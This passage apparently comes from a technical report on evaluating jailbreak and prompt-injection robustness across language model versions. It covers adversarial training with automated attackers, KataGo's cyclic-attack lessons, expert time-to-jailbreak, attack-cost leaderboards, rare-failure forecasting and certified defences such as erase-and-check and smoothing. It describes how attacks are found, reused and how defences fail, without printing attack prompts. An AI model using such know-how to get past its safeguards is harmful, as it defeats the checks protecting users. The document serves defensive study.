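OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used about as much computing power to train an attacker as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and attacks from the attacker's predecessors to train models from GPT-5.2 onwards. Most of the attacks were prompt injections. The attacker was trained less on getting harmful answers to users' own requests, so the results may not carry over fully to refusals.

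The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each held-out group and 89% in the best one. Label errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of the tests, but they probably don't explain a failure rate close to half.

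In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in scenarios from a public competition. Its success rate fell with every version and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed attacks that people had written for the competition, none worked on GPT-5.6.

Neither result shows how GPT-5.6 would do against a new attacker who adapts to it. GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so it had already learned to resist their style. The human attacks were not used in training, but the people who wrote them had not been able to study GPT-5.6.

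### Learning from a few examples

A developer responding to a new jailbreak may have only a few examples of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests this situation by training a guard model on a few examples of each attack. The guard substantially reduced the success of similar jailbreaks and of others outside the training distribution, while refusing only modestly more harmless requests. An important step was "jailbreak proliferation", in which a language model writes many more attacks like those observed. Sangfor's guardrail system similarly expands 30 examples into thousands.

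The consistency training of Han and colleagues uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with disguised versions. In the older form of the method, the model learns to reproduce refusals written in advance. In the new form, the model writes its own answer to the disguised prompt. A frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer by how likely the copy would be to write it. Training makes the model more likely to write tokens that score well. Because the copy would usually refuse the plain request, this teaches the model to refuse the disguised one.

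Han and colleagues tested transfer to new topics by giving three open models 100 other requests with the same kind of disguise. Before training, attacks succeeded on 32%, 38% and 36% of the requests. Afterwards the rates were 0%, 0% and 1% with the new form, and 0%, 4% and 0% with the older one. This is strong evidence of transfer between topics, although even zero successes in 100 is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% among similar prompts.

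The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on 97% of the requests against the untrained models, far more than the fixed prompts had, but on only about 1% against models given the new form of training. For the older form, the paper gives conflicting figures, from an average of 5% in its results to 87% in its introduction, so it is unclear how much better the new form is. On one model, the older form also caused much more over-refusal.

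The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed training budget, so a stronger one might have done better. The method also depends on the frozen copy refusing the plain request. It can extend an existing refusal to new disguises, but it helps little with a request that the model answers even without a disguise.

A more direct test of transfer between kinds of attack appears in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens). The researchers trained it on one family of harmful prompts at a time and compared the results with training on all three:

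| Harmful prompts used in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Machine-optimised strings only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training only on plain requests, without jailbreaks, worked about as well as training on everything. This is likely because the model could already detect disguised harmful requests, and training strengthened the connection between detecting and refusing them. If so, a fix may work far beyond its training examples, at least against attacks that don't interfere with detection. However, the rejection rates are averages, so they could be high even if the model is weak against one kind of attack.

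### KataGo and the cyclic attack

The most thorough test of repeated attack and retraining comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and users can set how many positions (called visits) it examines for each move. It is superhuman with 64 visits or more.

In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a smaller group. KataGo wrongly rated the ring as safe until it was too late to prevent its capture. People can learn the trick and easily explain to a beginner how to avoid it.

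KataGo's developer began adding positions from this attack to the training data in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of the program's practice games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. The retrained program resisted the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether it could resist new adversaries (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

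Researchers continued training the earlier adversaries against the improved version of KataGo. A new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which started from an early stage of training to encourage variety, found a different weakness: it lured KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbade the move. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. It worked less well when KataGo searched further.

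The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, Tseng and colleagues had an adversary that built a larger ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, which was its opponent in 18% of the training games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. With a modest amount of search, it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, so it showed little sign of forgetting. But after most rounds, further training enabled the adversary to win again.

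| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

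The researchers trained the fresh adversary without using any of the intermediate versions. Training took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, yet the adversary still learned a version of the ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games, and extra training didn't help it much. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo harder to attack when it searched further. But 4% underestimates the worst case, because the final adversary of the nine rounds won 42% of games even when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions.

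All the adversaries in the nine rounds used some form of the ring attack, with rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People consider these differences minor and find one form about as hard to defend against as another, but training KataGo on one form did not reliably protect it against the next. By human standards, this is like a language model failing on new wordings of a prompt it was trained on. KataGo was also vulnerable to the gift attack, which is an entirely different kind.

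The type of neural network was not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that uses a transformer, the design behind language models, and an adapted ring attack won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Other researchers found that same year that a hybrid of the two designs was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to exploit them.

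### What Go shows about language models

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there. The program is superhuman, the attacker has few legal moves, and a program can become more robust without getting worse at ordinary play. If nine rounds were not enough under these conditions, a developer has little reason to assume they will be enough for a language model.

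But a chatbot can refuse whenever it is unsure, while KataGo has to find a good move, so developers can make a fix cover more prompts by accepting more over-refusal. Language models also learn about harm from a huge range of text before safety training begins, whereas KataGo seems never to have learned to recognise a ring as such. The results in *AttentionSwitch* fit this, since training on plain requests could hardly have worked so well if the model had been unable to recognise disguised ones. But recognition is not enough, since the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested labelled nearly all harmful requests as unsafe and still complied with most of them.

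The attackers' resources differ as well. Tseng and colleagues could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days of computing. A company can slow such a search by limiting queries or closing accounts, unless the model's weights are public. But once someone has found an attack, other people can reuse it, and a human expert could reproduce several of the Go attacks by hand.

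The most useful lesson from Go for judging a record of fixes is that the results depend on who does the testing. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary then won 81%. GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 is more like the few percent than the 81%, because GPT-Red's prompts were part of the training. Wallace and colleagues did reduce the problem of shared blind spots by training their attacker against many different defenders. Training a new attacker from a different starting model, with no access to GPT-Red's attacks, could test whether this was enough.

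In Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, so more varied attack methods that need less computing power could matter more than additional rounds of the same kind.

### Teaching the reasons

A beginner at Go can avoid the ring attack after one explanation, without practising against every form of it. Language models can also learn from explanations, which may help a fix cover more of the prompts nobody has tried. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to almost zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas themselves, a very different task from giving advice. Stories about AI systems behaving well and documents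 about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

The researchers also trained models directly on situations like those in the test. Scores on the test improved, but results on separate audits did not. A developer with only the test would have seen success whether or not the audit results improved.

These experiments measured how the models behaved when no attacker was searching for exceptions. They are evidence that reasons can carry over to new situations, but weaker evidence about resistance to jailbreaks. The approach also hasn't solved the general problem of poor generalization at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

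A developer could test whether explanations help by training two copies of the same model version on the same jailbreaks, one with bare refusals and the other with refusals that explain what is wrong with the request. If explanations help, the second copy should resist new kinds of attack and a new attacker better than the first, without refusing more harmless prompts.

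## Bounding the worst case of a single version

A version that resists every attack on record may still lose to a new attacker, as KataGo did. To judge a single version, we want to know its worst-case failure $w_n$, the highest failure probability over all harmful prompts. Nobody can calculate $w_n$ for a real language model, but a successful attack can give a lower bound and a proof can give an upper bound.

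Suppose an attacker sends version 5 the same prompt ten times and gets ten harmful answers. We can then be 95% confident that this prompt's failure probability is above 74%, and $w_5$ is at least as high as that probability. If the attacker picked the prompt because it had already produced harmful answers, only answers collected after that choice should count.

A certificate is a proof that no prompt in a stated set has a failure probability above some bound, such as 1%. If the set contains all harmful prompts, $w_n$ is also at most 1%. If it leaves some out, one of those could still make $w_n$ 100%.

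A failed search gives neither bound. With growing disguise, a tester who tries depths 1 to 10 on version 10 gets ten refusals, although $w_{10} = 1$. The tester does learn something about how much effort it takes to find a working prompt, and a real attacker has to make that effort.

### Hours to the first success

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) said the team had broken every model it had tried. One model took about 10 minutes, and another released six months later took more than 7 hours.

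According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, both tests concerned biological misuse. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier model, but the expert had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The Institute doesn't name the models, which may come from different companies, so the two times don't show how much any one company's models improved.

The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, but the attacker's effort rose about fortyfold. Comparing worst-case failure would have missed this difference between the models. NIST encourages this kind of progress by advising that new exploits be made too expensive for attackers.

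A single search time is a weak measurement, because the expert may have been lucky or unlucky. Suppose the expert's chance of succeeding in the next minute stays the same throughout a search. If two models were equally hard to break, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about 2% of cases. The difference is probably real, but the factor of 40 could be far off. The Institute also picked these two tests to illustrate progress, which makes it more likely that luck contributed to the difference.

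The result depends heavily on which harmful prompts X includes. For one model, Davies reported that the first success took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. If X contains all the prompts that the developer's policy forbids, the time for that model is about 10 minutes. A developer who reports 5 hours has to say that the claim covers only biological misuse.

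A more capable next version won't necessarily be harder to break. In a public attack competition, the models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Davies credits the improvement in robustness mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. Attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defences improved, so the time it took to break a model in 2025 may overstate how long an attacker would need in 2026.

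### Testing each version afresh

Each version needs a new search by attackers who can study it, because the developer has already trained on the old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences with methods adapted to each one. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), these attacks broke through defences that were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

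The developer should set a time limit in advance and include the time spent on failed searches. Suppose five teams each spend up to 40 hours on version 5. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 31 hours, and two reach the limit without success. The successful searches took about 17 hours on average, but this average leaves out the 80 hours spent on the failed ones. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate of the average time needed is the total time divided by the number of successes, or 132/3 = 44 hours.

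If all five teams had failed, 200 hours of searching would give 95% confidence that the average time needed to succeed is at least 67 hours. This is a lower bound on the average time an attack takes, not an upper bound on $w_5$. It applies only to teams that search in the same way, and a team with a better method might need ten minutes.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the dollar costs of attacks on four leading models, which FAR.AI compared in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together.

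To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to pass three rounds of tests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. It had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
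|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The table shows that $w_n$ is high for Grok and Gemini. Each universal jailbreak succeeded on at least about three quarters of the requests in some area, and the highest failure probability can't be below the average.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are much weaker evidence about $w_n$. If 1,000 random combinations include no universal jailbreak, as many as 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal at 95% confidence, or 300,000 out of 100 million. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost for someone who tries combinations at random with FAR.AI's tools, and a more skilled attacker might pay less.

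The comparison also leaves out the strongest kind of attack, in which the attacker revises a prompt in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues postponed such attacks to later editions. Franco's automated attackers did get harmful answers from Fable 5. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety".

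Even some of the tested combinations may have produced harmful answers from Claude or GPT, but on too few requests to count. The automated judge also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled. If it missed the same share in the main test, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

Comparing Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3 shows why a developer should report jailbreak results by subject. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so testing only biology would have suggested a complete fix. But in the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

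### Measuring attacks by computing power

Two attacks can make the same number of queries but use very different amounts of computation. One may send a ready-made text, while another runs the model more than a hundred times to choose its next prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore add up the arithmetic operations that the target model, any attacking model and the judge perform. They plot the share of requests broken against the average computation per request, and use the plot to find how much computation it takes to break half of the requests.

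The evaluation used three attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten queries per request. The template attack disguises the request using prewritten prompts. The rewriting attack has a second model revise the prompt after each failure, and the gradient attack uses the target model's gradients to optimise a string of characters.

The most relevant results for a sequence of versions come from Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers published it after each stage of training. The table gives the share of requests broken within ten queries. In brackets is the computing power needed to break half, in trillions of operations:

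| Training completed | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Example answers | 31% (never) | 42% (never) | 50% (52) |
| Preferences between answers | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

Training on example answers made the model much more robust, but the next two stages undid part of the improvement. The template attack, which used the least computing power of the three attacks, needed half as much against the final model as against the one trained on example answers. These later stages were not safety training rounds, but a developer who applied them after a successful round of safety training would have released a less robust model.

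The compute figures are only rough. By the paper's own formula, judging a single answer should take about 30 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals in the table. The success rates don't depend on that formula, and they show the same loss of robustness.

Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained for safety with reinforcement learning. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75% and the template attack's from 86% to 83%, but the gradient attack's rose from 36% to 67%. They suspect that the safety training used only attacks in natural language. A developer who tested only the rewriting attack would see an improvement and miss the increased vulnerability to the gradient attack.

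An attacker can choose the easiest method, so a version's score should be the lowest effort found for any method, not the average across methods. For Qwen3-4B, the template attack took the least effort to break half the requests both before and after safety training, and that effort rose by only about 16%.

The choice of method matters for larger models too. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed for the gradient attack rose by a factor of 20, but for the template attack it rose by a factor of only 2.8. An attacker can also optimise strings on a small model and use them against a larger one. Strings optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of the requests against Qwen3-8B.

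None of these attacks was designed to beat a particular defence, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The resources these attacks used are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker would need against a leading commercial model.

### When the attacker can try again

An attacker doesn't need a prompt that works reliably. If a prompt has failure probability f and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is

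$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

For f = 0.1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after about 3,000. The average number of tries needed is 1/f, so if each answer costs one cent, the attacker pays $10 on average. Reducing f to one in a million raises the average cost to $10,000. A test with 1,000 answers could miss this difference, because it would find no failures 37% of the time when f is 0.1% and almost always when f is one in a million.

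In practice, the attacker also has to recognise a correct answer among the failures, and may lose access to the model before one comes.

Failures can also add up across prompts. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk of n prompts as the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer when each is sent once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

If 10,000 different prompts each have an independent 0.01% chance of getting a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A developer who expects billions of prompts therefore has to estimate the probability of failures far too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

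### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

Jones and colleagues forecast these rare failures in four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from some source, such as a language model that writes questions about a dangerous topic.
2. Estimate the failure probability of each prompt.
3. Fit a curve to the ten highest values.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected after release.

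The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For many sources, the highest values should follow approximately

$$\ln \frac{1}{Q(n)} = c\,n^{-b}$$

where c and b are positive numbers estimated from the sample. Each time n grows tenfold, the left side shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2, and that a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of this table:

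| One prompt in | Has a failure probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have revealed no failures. Yet a million prompts from the same source are forecast to include one that causes a failure about a third of the time.

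To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated many questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

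Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this from the token probabilities without generating any answers, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%.

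The method can also help testers choose which model to use as the attacker. With a fixed budget, they might generate 50,000 prompts with a cheap model or 5,000 with a better one. The forecasts correctly identified the more successful option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

However, the forecast only covers a finite number of prompts. As n grows, the right side of the formula tends to 0, so Q(n) tends to 1 whatever the test results were. The curve therefore can't show that $w_n$ is small, and a forecast of $w_n = 1$ would reflect the choice of curve rather than evidence about the model.

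A new disguise also violates the assumption that prompts keep coming from the tested source. A developer can make a separate forecast for each known type of attack, but has no samples of types that nobody has invented yet.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

A developer who can read the token probabilities can look for rare failures on a particular prompt without sampling thousands of answers. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, follow the most probable beginnings of an answer. They keep at most two possible next tokens at each step and stop after eight tokens, which gives up to 256 beginnings. A judge model labels each beginning, and they add up the probabilities of those labelled harmful.

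They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests. When the software always picked the most probable token, none of the models gave a harmful answer. The harmful probability the method found was nevertheless very different:

| Model | Plain requests | Worst of 18 disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 14.4% |

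Mistral looked about 50 times worse than the Qwen models on plain requests, but the Qwen models were worse with the 18 disguises. Hidden failures on plain requests are therefore a poor predictor of the worst case under attack.

The score predicts real failures to some extent. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 540 combinations of request and disguise. Combinations with higher scores tended to produce harmful answers more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). Choosing the highest-scoring disguise for each request gave a success rate 2.6 to 7.4 times as high as choosing a disguise at random.

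A low score isn't an upper bound, because the method ignores the beginnings it doesn't follow. Suppose the beginnings it follows have a total probability of 60%, and the ones labelled harmful account for 5 percentage points of that. The true figure could be from 5% to 45%, because any share of the remaining 40% could be harmful. Eight tokens are also only a few words, so the judge can assess whether the model has started to comply but not whether the finished answer would be harmful.

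Kapoor and colleagues also used the score to guide an automated attacker, and compared it with the same attacker guided by a judge of the model's answers. Against Llama-3.1-8B, each succeeded in a little under 60% of runs, but at least one succeeded in 78%. The score-guided attacker succeeded in about half of the runs where the judge-guided one failed. So even changing how a search ranks its candidates can turn many failures into successes.

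### A certificate from erasing tokens

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, can guarantee protection against attacks nobody has tried. It uses a safety filter, a separate model that labels a text harmful or harmless. For attacks that add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request, the procedure is:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains.
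3. Continue until 20 tokens are gone.
4. Refuse the prompt if the filter labels any of these 21 texts harmful.

Suppose the filter recognises a request as harmful, and an attacker adds 15 tokens to it. After 15 erasures, the filter checks the original request, so the system refuses, whichever tokens the attacker chose and however much computing power went into choosing them. Each request has about 10^100 possible additions, and 21 checks are enough to cover them all.

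The cost rises steeply if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, because the procedure then has to try more ways of erasing them. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

The guarantee covers only requests that the filter catches in their original form. If the filter catches 95% of a list of harmful requests, the guarantee applies to that 95%. It doesn't cover an attacker who adds 21 tokens, translates the request or rephrases it, because erasing tokens won't recover a text that the filter has been shown to catch.

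More checks also mean more over-refusal, since a harmless prompt is refused if the filter flags any shortened version. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The real increase would be smaller, because the shortened texts are so similar that the errors would overlap.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that erase-and-check increased Llama-3-8B's response time from 0.85 to 4.2 seconds and reduced its accuracy on harmless tasks from 96.5% to 88.5%. An attack that optimises strings of characters still succeeded 12.4% of the time. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover requests that the filter misses or additions longer than the limit.

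### Voting over altered copies

Another family of certificates comes from randomized smoothing, first developed for image classifiers. SmoothLLM, the best-known version for language models, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy, and follows the majority of the responses. A few random changes should ruin an optimised string without hiding the meaning of an ordinary request.

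*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. Let a be the probability that the random changes stop the attack in one copy. With N copies, the probability that they stop it in at least half is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if a = 80% but only 62% of the time if a = 50%, so the guarantee depends on knowing a.

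To calculate a, the proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In experiments with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero at some point.

The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. Suppose the random changes reach k characters in 80% of copies and ε is 10%. Then a is at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the guaranteed success rate with ten copies falls from 99.4% to 96.6%. The attacker's maximum chance of success rises more than fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.4%.

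This guarantee is more realistic, but researchers must estimate ε from known attacks. An attack that disguises a request through its meaning, rather than with a fragile string, may work almost as well after a few characters change. The certificate therefore covers only attacks at least as fragile as it assumes, and an attacker can look for sturdier ones.

### How many changed tokens can a vote withstand?

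A guarantee can avoid other assumptions about the attack if it limits how many tokens the attacker may change. Cheng and colleagues hide randomly selected tokens in a prompt, ask the model whether to refuse what remains, and repeat this many times. The system follows the majority decision. The researchers also train the model to handle incomplete prompts.

Suppose a harmful prompt has N tokens, each sample keeps k of them, and the attacker replaces r. The probability that a sample contains none of the replaced tokens is

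$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Those samples look exactly as they did before the attack, so the model's votes on them stay the same. In the worst case, the attacker turns every vote on the other samples against refusal. The share of votes for refusal can then fall by up to 1 − ρ, and the share against can rise by the same amount. Refusal is therefore sure to win only if its original lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ).

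Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so ρ has to be above one half. If each sample keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of samples, which may be enough to reverse the majority. The proof then certifies nothing. But the paper's theorem asks only for a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, which doesn't follow from the proof, and the numbers of tokens it reports as certified are much too high:

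| Tokens kept | Most replaced tokens the proof can cover | Median the paper reports | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

The corrected figures show a much harsher trade-off. Covering six replaced tokens requires that the model receive only a tenth of each prompt, and its test score is then half of what it is at 70%. Guessing would score 25%. Certification also takes a lot of computation, since the researchers used 100,000 random samples to estimate the vote.

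The defence may still work well against real attacks. When it kept 70% of the tokens, the success rate of an optimisation-based attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this is only a test result, and an attacker who studies the defence could succeed more often.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents another smoothing defence, which works with any language model and did well against both established and adaptive attacks. To use its guarantee to bound $w_n$, a developer needs to know which prompts it covers and under what assumptions. Good results against adaptive attacks can't extend the guarantee to other prompts.

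### What a certificate covers when the model changes

All these certificates cover prompts that differ in a limited way from a request the system already handles correctly. To bound $w_n$ over all of X, the developer would have to show that every harmful prompt is within that limit of such a request. A long story with a harmful question hidden in it may share hardly any tokens with the plain question, so certificates for 20 added tokens or six replaced tokens would not cover it.

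A certificate can still settle some questions that testing can't. Suppose prompt 1,001 consists of a request from the developer's list followed by 15 meaningless tokens. If the filter catches the request, erase-and-check blocks prompt 1,001, even though nobody has tested it. The certificate doesn't apply if prompt 1,001 is instead the same request rewritten as a scene in a play.

After retraining the filter, the developer can recheck the guarantee by running the filter once on each of the 1,000 listed requests. Each request it still catches restores the guarantee for about 10^100 prompts. If the filter stays the same and runs separately from the main model, retraining the main model can't cause a regression on any of these prompts.
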